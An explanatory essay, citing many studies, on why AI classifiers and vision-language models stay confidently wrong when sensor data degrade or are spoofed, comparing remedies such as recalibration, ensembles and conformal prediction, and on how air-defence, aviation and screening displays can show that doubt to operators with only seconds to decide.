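A model's stated confidence can stay almost constant while its accuracy falls. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photographs under 19 conditions, and its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout. In severe darkness its accuracy was 22%. Ferdous's other paper, dated a day later, gives 60% for the same model and level of darkening, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to the part of an image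 that contained the answer, and accuracy fell sharply while mean confidence barely changed.

Faults in several inputs at once are worse than a fault in one. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four models that combined pictures with retrieved documents. Their accuracy was 92.5% to 94.2% on clean inputs but 41.3% to 59.9% under stress, with an expected calibration error of 0.156 to 0.303. Blurred pictures and unreliable documents together reduced every model's accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupted text, images and sound together. Across four models, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17% to 32%.

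Road-traffic detectors gave a more mixed result. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from the BDD100K driving dataset. They then tested the detectors on ACDC, which contains fog, rain, snow and night scenes.

| Detector | ECE, clear weather | Worst ECE, bad conditions | Fall in detection score at night |
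|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (three versions) | 0.016–0.021 | 0.019 | 53–58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.284 (rain) | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 (night) | 63% |

The YOLO figures are less reassuring than they look because ECE covers only the objects that a detector reports, so a missed truck has no effect on it. At night, each YOLO version found only about five of the 22 trucks in the test. DETR was already a weak detector in clear weather, so the weather did not cause most of its calibration error.

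Bad data remain a problem with sensor fusion. *MSC-Bench* (2025) grades faults in driving systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser beams. Its camera fault has three levels, which remove two, four or five camera views. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that existing fusion methods get substantially worse when the data from either sensor are missing, corrupted or noisy.

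Most of the vision-language models in these tests are far smaller than the leading commercial systems of late 2026, which may do better, but small models are the ones that fit on a vehicle or a drone. Ferdous found that going from two billion to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised the internal ranking figure from 80% to 98%.

### Six remedies and what they cost

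A "run" in this table is one calculation by the classifier.

| Remedy | Extra computing for each recommendation | Against deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| Carry sensor uncertainty through | Almost none with a formula; otherwise one run per sample | Fails if the false signal reports high accuracy |
| Recalibration | Almost none | Fails, because past results don't include the attack |
| Ensemble | One run for each extra member | Weak, because every member receives the same false data |
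| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Very little, or up to one extra run | Catches crude fakes, misses realistic ones |
| Conformal prediction | Almost none | Its guarantee no longer holds |
| Withholding advice | None | An attacker can keep confidence high, or push it down to silence the system |

If one run takes 50 milliseconds, five runs in sequence take a quarter of a second, which hardly matters to a ship's crew with 16 seconds for review. A hundred runs would take five seconds, almost a third of their time, unless the computer can run them in parallel.

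### Carrying sensor uncertainty through

The terrain computer subtracts the height of the ground ahead from the aircraft's altitude. If the errors in altitude and position are independent, the uncertainty in the clearance follows from

σ_c² = σ_h² + (g × σ_p)²

Here σ_c, σ_h and σ_p are the standard deviations, or typical errors, in clearance, altitude and position, and g is the slope of the ground. Suppose the calculated clearance is 600 feet, the ground rises one foot for every two feet forward, and the typical errors are 50 feet in altitude and 300 feet in position. The typical error in clearance is then 158 feet, and if errors follow a bell curve, the confidence that the aircraft will clear the ridge is above 99.9%. If the typical position error grows to 1,200 feet, the typical error in clearance becomes 602 feet and the confidence falls to 84%, although the calculated clearance is still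 600 feet.

The method depends on σ matching the actual error. A spoofed receiver can report high accuracy while giving a false position, and the formula then assigns that position a high confidence.

Fusion software needs the same information about each sensor. Suppose a camera classifier gives a 99% chance that a track is hostile and a radar classifier gives 20%. Starting from even odds and treating the two as independent, the software multiplies their odds, 99 and 1/4, and gets about 25 to 1, or 96%, because the camera's overconfident figure outweighs the radar's. If the software lowers the camera's figure to 60% because of fog, the result is 27%.

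Newer systems learn this adjustment. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives each sensor a confidence score and weights its data accordingly. *RAF* (2026) estimates reliability for each pixel of the camera image, so the system can still use the rest of the image when spray covers part of the lens. It does not yet do this for LiDAR or radar. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) instead changes the training, penalising any single sensor's branch whose confidence exceeds that of the combined result.

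### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration uses past results to correct the percentages. In its most common form, temperature scaling, an engineer divides all the scores by one number, T, chosen so that the percentages best match the actual results on a set of test cases. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it.

The correction suits the conditions in which the engineer chose T. Ovadia and colleagues found that it reduced the median ECE only from 0.102 to 0.072 on distorted ImageNet photographs. In a test of predicting clicks on advertisements, it worsened the median from 0.097 to 0.113.

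On Ferdous's food photographs, the correction that worked best for clean images made calibration worse in severe darkness. On clean images, the model stated about 90% confidence but was right 99% of the time, so the best T was 0.5, which turns 90% into nearly 99%. This cut the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, the model was already overconfident, and the same correction raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

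*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that rescaling also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. A wrong answer that had a higher confidence than a right one before the correction still does afterwards. Better calibration does not restore lost detections either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which recalibration improved confidence in fog, but the detector still located objects less well.

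Retraining can change the order. Cui and colleagues showed models clean and corrupted versions of the same image and rewarded them for being less confident about the corrupted one. Together with a reward for ranking right answers above wrong ones, this cut the ECE by 11% to 14%, but it was still about 0.3. Their test was also mild. Even severe corruption lowered the accuracy of conventionally trained models by less than three points, so many of the questions probably did not depend on fine detail in the pictures.

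### Ensembles and unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble averages the percentages from several separately trained models. The models tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three models give 97%, 60% and 35% for the same label, the average is 64%, and the wide spread is also a sign that the input may be unfamiliar.

The ensemble was the best general method in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, with a median ECE of 0.032 on distorted ImageNet photographs. They used ten members but found that five, which need five times the computing and storage of one, gave most of the benefit. On the advertising data, however, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the ordinary network's 0.097.

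As with three iced-up speed probes, agreement within an ensemble proves little when all the members receive the same false data.

A separate detector can measure how far an input lies from the training data and lower the confidence when the distance is large. The simplest version checks the quality of the image first. Ferdous recommends this for severe darkness, where neither the stated nor the internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A practical limit could be set in metres, the scale Fauzan and Surya used. If a classifier starts failing in trials when visibility falls to 15 metres, an independent visibility sensor could disable it at 30.

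However, accurate data can also be unfamiliar, for example when a sensor detects a new type of enemy aircraft. A check for unfamiliar data can also miss a convincing decoy, because the decoy looks like something from the training set.

### Conformal prediction and its broken guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works as follows:

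1. Set aside 99 cases with known answers that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the right label.
3. Arrange the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the limit. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new case, list every label whose score is at or below the limit, which here means a confidence of at least 30%.

A track with 55% for airliner, 35% for military transport and 10% for fighter would produce a list of the first two.

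The guarantee holds however good or bad the classifier is, provided that the cases are exchangeable, which means here that the new case's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 cases. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being within the limit. Corruption breaks this assumption. In fog, the classifier's confidence in the right label tends to fall, so a foggy case is more likely to rank among the last ten.

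According to *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), engineers can restore the guarantee only if they know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, the new share of each class, or the right answers to recent cases. The researchers had none of this information when they tried their own method on distorted images, so they made no claim about how often its lists would contain the right label for those images. A crew flying into fog or jamming is unlikely to have it either. If no label reaches the 30% in the example, the list is empty, which is at least a visible sign of trouble.

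Missing data can also break the guarantee. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) removed fewer than 30% of the values in one column of a dataset. The success rate fell by more than 8% when the target was 80%, even with a version of the method designed for missing values. That version assumes that, given the other data, whether a value is missing is unrelated to the right answer. Jamming violates this assumption if it mostly happens near hostile aircraft.

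Even with clean data, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 2% of tracks are hostile, a system could list the right label for 92% of harmless tracks and none of the hostile ones, and still reach 90% overall. Setting a separate limit for each class fixes this, but it requires enough examples of each class, and hostile tracks are rare.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) applies the same idea to sensors, with a separate limit for each combination of working sensors. Six sensors have 63 combinations, and each needs its own test cases. The method handles missing sensors, which the software can identify, but it still counts a spoofed sensor as present.

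Another version adjusts the limit as results come in. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) reports that noise, communication failures or manipulation can corrupt those results and severely weaken the version's guarantee. In air defence, operators may not learn a track's true identity until long after the engagement.

### When to withhold advice

If p is the probability that the advice is right, W the cost of wrong advice and N the cost of giving none, the system should give advice when

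p > 1 − N/W

If wrong advice is 20 times as harmful as silence, p must be above 95%. If silence is more harmful than wrong advice, the threshold is below zero and the system should always give advice. The rule therefore suits targeting suggestions better than terrain warnings. It also depends on p being accurate. A system that displays 95% for flags that are right 28% of the time would pass nearly all of them.

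In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous tested whether a threshold chosen on clean photographs still worked on bad ones. The threshold let each model answer 90% of the clean photographs.

| Model | Condition | Answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Severe glare | 65% | 12% |
| 2 billion parameters | Severe darkness | 48% | 6% |
| 7 billion parameters | Severe glare | 44% | 0% |
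| 7 billion parameters | Severe darkness | 39% | 0% |

The larger model behaved as a designer would want, but with no errors in about 40 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as 7%. Both models were compressed to store each parameter in four bits. Compression lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than two points but cut its ranking figure from 95% to 80%. An engineer who shrinks a model to fit field equipment should therefore remeasure both its accuracy and its confidence.

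Withholding answers also leaves more work for the operator. The larger model withheld 10% of its answers on clean images and about 60% in glare or darkness, so the operator would have about six times as many cases to judge unaided, probably from the same poor images.

Some models can decline to answer if the designer offers the option. Fauzan and Surya found that models chose the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" more often as their accuracy fell. One model was slower to decline when the option was a plain "I don't know". Extra reasoning can make a model less likely to decline when the data are bad. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on clean inputs from 90% to 96%, but lowered the share of questions it declined from 81% to 51% when every input was corrupted.

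### When someone is trying to deceive the system

An attacker can target the confidence directly. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that lower a system's calculated uncertainty so that it gives false advice it would otherwise withhold, and others that raise the uncertainty so that it withholds good advice. Training a classifier on hostile examples is a common defence, but *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) warns that this can improve accuracy under attack while making the classifier worse at ranking cases by uncertainty.

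If false data look exactly like real data, no calculation based on them alone can lower the confidence. The designer has to estimate the chance that the data are bad from another source, such as a radio beam, other aircraft in the area or a warning of spoofing there. That estimate can replace the 30% in the earlier formula, but the error rates for bad data will still be wrong because they came from accidental faults. If an attacker can make harmless and hostile tracks look alike, a flag gives no information, and the chance that a flagged track is hostile returns to 2%. That chance is even lower if the attacker can also hide the hostile tracks.

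## Showing doubt to an operator who has seconds

A confidence figure can stay high when the data behind it are false, so it should not be the only sign of doubt on the screen. The display can also show the condition of the sensors and any evidence against the system's conclusion.

| What the display shows | Question it answers | Example | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely is the recommendation to be right? | "Hostile, 60%" | 1 to 2 seconds |
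| Sensor condition | Are the data behind it recent and complete? | "Data link lost" | About 1 second per item |
| Contrary evidence | What doesn't fit the recommendation? | "On our aircraft's return route" | 1 to 2 seconds per item, plus time to weigh it |

The reading time for confidence comes from Price's *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (2012), in which people identified a confidence level as 25%, 50% or 75%. They took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds with no other task, and about 1.6 to 2 seconds while playing a game similar to Tetris. The other times are estimates that assume an ordinary reading speed of four words a second.

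Sensor condition comes from the input checks, so it can reveal a dead data link even when the software still calculates 95% confidence, but not a spoofed signal that has passed every check. Contrary evidence, such as a radio beam that disagrees with GPS, can expose the spoofing, but it takes the longest to read and judge.

### Status or command: the first icing experiment

The best-known experiments on this choice involve ice on aircraft. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two need nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power to recover from a wing stall, but usually has to pull the nose up and retract the flaps to recover from a tailplane stall.

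Pilots have little evidence for deciding which it is. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, surveyed 386 regional airline pilots, and 93% said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, but pilots often can't see the tailplane.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays meant to help pilots respond to ice on the aircraft. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display showing what to do. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator: eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with none. The aid was right 70% of the time.

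Both displays improved pilots' performance when they were accurate but worsened it when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues, whose team included Sarter, report that pilots stalled on 30% of approaches without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Their chart does not separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm when the display presented it as a command, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

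If those rates apply to all the approaches, an aid that is right 70% of the time gives an average stall rate of

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%

That is worse than the 30% stall rate without the aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match that rate. A buyer who heard only that the aid cut stalls from 30% to 18% when it was right would overestimate its value.

The two accounts of the experiment differ slightly in their conclusions. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues think a command may still be better when a pilot has to act at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of sometimes taking the wrong action.

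The second recommendation depends on what the wrong action would do. With icing, a wrong command is most dangerous at the urgent moment, because the correct response may be the opposite of the one commanded. A command makes more sense when the same action works whatever the cause. For example, an aircraft low among mountains should climb whether the crew have misread the map or drifted off course.

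### Updating the confidence: the second icing experiment

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, kept the icing task but changed what pilots knew about the aid. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The other saw the aid's confidence in its current advice and its confidence on the previous four approaches.

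Pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls. According to Price, the group with the fixed figure made twice as many errors. The pilots with the updated figure also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This matters under time pressure because a pilot who has started the wrong recovery may have only one chance to change it.

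But the experiment gave the pilots an accurate confidence figure. Price quotes the definition as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". The result therefore shows that good confidence information helps, but not what happens when bad data make that information wrong.

It also doesn't establish how much attention the extra display requires. The pilots had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the extra display had not added to the pilots' workload. Price objects that a test everyone fails can't show which display was more demanding.

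Both simulations differ from real flying in ways that could bias the results in either direction. In the first, 16 of the 20 approaches involved ice, so pilots were expecting it, whereas a pilot in service might be slower to recognise it. The aid was wrong often enough in both experiments to give pilots plenty of practice at doubting it, but a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would give them almost none. The researchers also chose when the aid would be wrong, so its errors didn't have to coincide with errors in other instruments, although they might in a common-cause failure.

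### When showing confidence made little difference

Price pointed out that earlier experiments had no group that was not shown the software's confidence, and ran an experiment with such a group. A hundred young adults had 45 seconds to choose the best of 15 prescription drug plans, with a suggestion from software. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw the software's confidence as a number, a pie chart with a number, a scale with words such as "good" or "bad", or a cartoon face.

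No format did better than any other. When the confidence matched how often the advice was right, people who saw it chose correctly in about 71% of trials, compared with 69% for those who did not.

A likely reason is that everyone could see the table of plans. People without a confidence figure also agreed less often with bad suggestions, so they were probably checking the table. A confidence figure may be more useful to a radar operator who cannot check the answer this way. The participants also had little at stake, since they lost only points for a wrong answer.

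Price then made the displayed confidence unrelated to accuracy. The display still showed 25%, 50% or 75%, but the advice was right 67% of the time at every level. People agreed with the advice less at 25% than at 50%, but so did the group without a display, probably because the questions themselves differed. At each level, the gap in agreement between people with and without a display was less than 0.2 points on a four-point scale, so most people who saw the figure seem to have largely ignored it.

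Low confidence had a clearer effect in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis using an AI aid that was about 80% accurate. When the aid showed low confidence, participants agreed with it less and took longer, but their diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly.

High confidence was associated with a very small drop in diagnostic performance. The paper suggests that people may have relied too much on the aid, but this explanation is weak because high confidence did not significantly increase how often they agreed with the aid.

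### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

If a number alone does little, a designer could also show the system's reasons, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In Tatasciore et al. (2024), people managed uncrewed vehicles with the help of automated advice. They used the advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster when they were shown more of the reasoning behind it.

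A similar experiment, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found no gain in accuracy. Participants could check the advice with a calculator at a small financial cost, and those who saw more of the reasoning checked less often. If that happened in a control room, operators might feel better informed without catching more errors.

Two studies from 2026 found similar problems with explanations from AI:

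- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence nevertheless rose over the course of the test. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many of them were also rejecting good advice.
- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came on questions that the AI had got wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed.

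An explanation usually gives reasons for the recommendation, and software can produce coherent reasons from false data. This gives designers a reason to use the space for contrary evidence instead. None of these experiments directly compared explanations with contrary evidence, so a designer who makes this change should test it.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has several levels instead of simply on or off. Suppose that the software in the earlier radar example divides its 680 flags, of which 190 were right, into two grades:

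| Grade | Tracks flagged | Actually hostile | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Possible | 480 | 50 | 10% |

The grades show the crew which flags rest on strong evidence and which on weak, although the software detects no more than it did before. A crew who can examine only 200 tracks will find 140 hostile ones if they start with the upper grade, compared with about 56 if they choose flags at random. But if the crew come to treat "possible" as "safe", they will miss 50 of the 190 hostile tracks.

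People can use graded confidence levels to decide when to follow a system's advice. Price describes a 2009 experiment in which Spain and Bliss gave people 24 target-detection trials at each of three confidence levels. A target was present in 75%, 50% or 25% of the trials, matching the level shown. Participants followed the advice most at the highest level. When the image was poor, they tended to follow high-confidence advice but rely on their own judgement when confidence was low.

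Participants trusted the software more when the instructions described it as an expert system, although nothing else had changed. A supplier's brochure or a confident briefing could therefore reduce the benefit of a careful display.

Bad data can also lead the software to grade harmless tracks "probable", so the crew examine the wrong ones first. The software should lower or remove the grade when the sensors behind it fail.

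### Choosing the format

People read confidence faster from a number or a short word than from a colour. In Price's timing test, people with no other task needed 1.12 seconds for either a plain number or a scale with words, and 1.52 seconds for a colour. Colour can also be ambiguous. In Spain and Bliss's display, red marked the highest confidence that a target was present, but an operator could reasonably read it as a warning not to trust the system. Colour works better as a second cue alongside a word or number.

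Three or four levels of confidence are probably enough. An operator with seconds to decide is unlikely to act differently at 83% confidence than at 86%, and few systems are calibrated well enough for that difference to be meaningful.

Combining formats only sometimes helps. Adding a number to a pie chart cut reading time from 1.98 to 1.60 seconds while people were playing the block game. But a review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, describes a target identification task in which people did worse with a symbol and a written confidence than with the symbol alone. That result is the better guide for a radar screen, because identifying a target is a harder task than reading a level. The same review found that animated displays of uncertainty were generally less effective than still ones.

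Uncertainty about position is easier to show in a picture than in words. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) discusses two tasks, locating a submarine and identifying radar contacts, in which pictures of uncertainty improved performance. A circle that grows around a contact's last known position until the next report arrives shows both how old the data is and how far the contact could have moved.

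When the display shows the age of data as a number, it should count from when the measurement was taken, not from when the data reached the screen. In Embry-Riddle's *General Aviation Pilots Need Improved Weather Displays, Research Suggests*, the meteorologist Thomas Guinn warns that a weather radar picture in the cockpit can show conditions from 15 minutes earlier. Labeling that picture "received 10 seconds ago" would be accurate but dangerous, because an aircraft flying at 120 miles an hour covers 30 miles in 15 minutes.

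The age of the sensor data and any failed source should appear beside the recommendation they affect. An operator who has to open a maintenance page to find them will rarely do so during an attack. The display doesn't need to list healthy sensors there, or sensors that the recommendation didn't use.

#### Constant display or only on change

A permanent indicator is easy to stop noticing, but one that appears only when something changes can interrupt the operator. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a compromise with 25 military students in charge of a simulated convoy. An eye-tracker followed where they looked, and the screen showed a message, a change of colour or a flashing box only if a student missed an important change for three seconds, such as the loss of a drone or a communications link.

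Performance improved significantly, even though 88% of the students said afterwards that they had not noticed the cues. But three seconds is a fifth of the review time in the earlier ship example. The eye-tracker is another sensor that can fail. The researchers discarded two students' results with the cues because they could not calibrate the tracker properly.

For a crew with little time, a reasonable design is a small permanent indicator of sensor condition that becomes prominent when something fails. It is permanent because a crew can take a blank space, like a silent warning system, as a sign that all is well. Bragg and colleagues placed a strip across the pilot's forward view for such alerts, since a sudden change there is hard to miss. The strip could extend to surround the affected instrument to show the pilot where to look.

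#### Saying that the system cannot advise

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards and research. Its example of good decision support includes an aid that notifies the person when it has too little data to make a recommendation.

"Unknown" beside a radar track could mean that the software examined good data and found no match, or that it had no data to examine. The operator should respond differently in each case. "Cannot identify: data link lost" makes the meaning clear in five words and shows what to repair or replace.

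### One track on two displays

Suppose a ship's crew has 16 seconds to review an aircraft they have been tracking for several minutes. The display can present the aircraft in two ways.

| | First display | Second display |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Hostile, 95% | Hostile, 66% |
| Identification | Not shown | No reply, 90 s old |
| Data link | Not shown | Lost for 4 min |
| Contrary evidence | Not shown | On our aircraft's return route |
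| Time to read | About 1 second | About 5 seconds |

In this invented case, the software started with even odds that the aircraft was hostile. The aircraft's course and speed multiplied the odds by 1.9. It had not replied to an electronic identification request, which multiplied the odds by 5. It was also missing from the list of friendly aircraft that arrives over the data link, which doubled the odds. The final odds were 19 to 1, or a 95% probability that the aircraft was hostile.

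Two of those three clues have lost their value. With the data link down, any friendly aircraft that took off in the last four minutes would be missing from the list. The identification result is 90 seconds old, and since then the aircraft has crossed paths with another, so the software may have attached the result to the wrong one. Without these clues, the odds are 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 66%. Such failures have happened before, as when identification equipment failed aboard the USS *Gettysburg*, the cruiser that shot down an American fighter in 2024.

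The software does not use flight routes, so its 66% does not account for the last line of the display. If friendly aircraft are three times as likely as hostile ones to be on that route, the odds that this aircraft is hostile fall to 0.63 to 1, or 39%, which makes it more likely to be friendly.

If the software can't recalculate the "95%", it should remove the figure from the screen. Keeping it and adding the two failure messages would leave the operator to work out how much of the 95% depended on the failed equipment, which is hardly possible in 16 seconds.

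### Whether the operator has time to read it

The second display takes four seconds longer to read, which is a quarter of the crew's review time. The extra information is still useful because the crew would have little reason to radio the aircraft if they saw only the first display. They also have time to make the call. Calling and waiting for an answer might take eight seconds, so reading and checking would take 13 of the 16 seconds.

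The experiments only partly support the objection. People in the breast cancer study took longer when confidence was low, and DST Group's review found a drawback to extra text. But Tatasciore et al. found that people reached correct decisions faster with more information, and in the 2026 study of persuasive explanations, only the most extreme version clearly slowed people down. However, most of these tasks allowed far more than 16 seconds, and none shows how a crew would read such a display with a missile on the way.

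A designer can apply a simple test. Let r be the time needed to read the doubt, v the time needed for the quickest useful check, and R the review time. The crew can check the recommendation if

r + v ≤ R

With 16 seconds, the crew in the example can read about the system's doubt and still make a decision. With six seconds, reading takes five and leaves too little time to decide. Showing doubt may still be useful then, but only if it directly changes the decision. For example, a standing order could say that the crew must not fire on a track marked "cannot identify" unless it is attacking. The display then needs to show only that message, because the commander has already weighed the risks.

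Crews can also do much of the reading before the deadline starts. In the example, the data link failed four minutes earlier, so the crew could have known about it long before they had to judge this aircraft. The second display would then take them about three and a half seconds to read instead of five. The freighter crew near Tel Aviv also had early notice, because the GPS failure messages came before the false terrain warning.

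## Choosing when the operator sees the advice

In the last example, the crew see "Hostile, 66%" before they form their own view. A designer could reverse the order, so that an officer labels the track from the radar picture before seeing the software's answer.

Showing the advice first saves time, because an operator who agrees can act at once. Asking for the operator's judgement first takes longer, but it can reveal that the judgement and the advice differ, which may be the only clue that one of them is based on bad data. An operator who has already seen the advice may never notice that the sensor data doesn't support it.

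Advice also makes people less willing to admit that they can't tell. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with advice from an AI. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to 7%. "Cannot identify" is sometimes the right label for a track, and an operator is more likely to choose it before the software has suggested another.

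The designer can choose whether to show the advice before or after the operator makes a judgment only when the operator already knows there is something to decide. A terrain warning has to come first, since the crew may not have noticed any danger.

### Why a deadline affects the two orders differently

Anchoring pulls people towards whichever answer they see or form first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people in a hurry stop adjusting away from that answer sooner. A deadline should therefore keep operators closer to whichever came first, the advice or their own judgement.

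An experiment by Cao and colleagues fits this prediction. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that when people saw AI advice after making a first decision, they moved towards it more often if they had longer to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues report that, in the same work, shortening the first look at the problem had no consistent effect on reliance. Time pressure therefore does not always make people trust machines more.

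### Luggage screening

Two laboratory experiments on luggage screening tested one order each. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some a less reliable one.

In the experiment where advice came before the search, having less time made people less accurate whether or not they had an aid. When advice came after the search, in the other experiment, only people working alone were less accurate with less time. This favours asking for the operator's judgement before showing the advice, although the comparison is between two experiments rather than between groups in the same one. Time pressure never improved the results, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

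Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each bag people searched. The 45 novices viewed each X-ray through a small window they moved with a mouse, and had either 5 or 10 seconds. For half the bags, a green or red signal, correct 85% of the time, appeared before the X-ray. People with 5 seconds detected threats less well and searched less of the bags that contained no threat. The signal lowered performance overall, probably because it was no better than the people using it.

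The 85% figure also combined two signals that differed greatly in reliability. In every 60 bags, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one threat, so a green signal was right 22 times out of 23, but a red one only 29 times out of 37. A screener with five seconds would do better to use them on the red bags, but could not tell this from the overall figure.

The design may exaggerate the effect of time. The program counted a missing answer as "no threat", so it may have recorded some weapons as missed because the operator was slow with the mouse.

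### Logic puzzles against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders. Participants played doctors who used a list of logical rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. With half a point for an inferior medicine, the AI alone would have scored 70%.

Some people saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others had to answer before they saw it. Time pressure came from a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds for each puzzle, plus 20 seconds for the second group to revise their answers after seeing the recommendation. Nobody had to stop when the timer ran out.

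In the larger experiment, each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Agreed with bad advice, no timer | Agreed with bad advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
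| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes inferior medicines as well as wrong ones. The timer significantly increased agreement with bad advice when people saw the advice first. With a timer, people who answered before seeing the advice agreed with bad advice less often than those who saw it first, but took 14 seconds longer on each puzzle. People scored similarly in both orders.

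Whether those 14 seconds are worthwhile depends on the job. At these speeds, a person with a timer would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first, and 22 if they gave their own answer first. Seeing the advice first would earn them about 22 points instead of 17, but they would also agree with about seven bad recommendations instead of four. That might be acceptable for someone clearing a queue of minor cases, but a ship's crew with one unknown aircraft gains nothing from being able to judge more.

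The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found a weaker effect. It alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. With a timer, agreement with bad advice rose from 51% to 56% when the advice came first and from 37% to 42% when it came second. The rise with advice first was not statistically significant. People who had worked against a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the blocks harder to compare. A crew that trains only on urgent cases might likewise rush cases that allow more time.

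People who often followed bad advice in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half too. On hard puzzles with a timer, answering before seeing the advice raised this group's score from 55% to 70%. The rest scored about the same with either order and were usually faster when they saw the advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an organisation could use training results to decide who should answer first.

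### Pathologists with ten seconds

The alien medicine task requires no expertise, so the result might not hold for professionals. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI estimate beside each image. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred before the countdown ended.

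The experts gave their own answers two weeks before they saw the advice. Few would have remembered those answers, so the experiment is closer to one that shows the advice first.

The researchers measured reliance on the AI as

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

A reliance score of 0 means the expert kept the original estimate, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's. An expert who first estimated 30%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

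Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Stuck on Suggestions* and obtained 0.48 and 0.54. The experts and images were the same, so this is not a replication.

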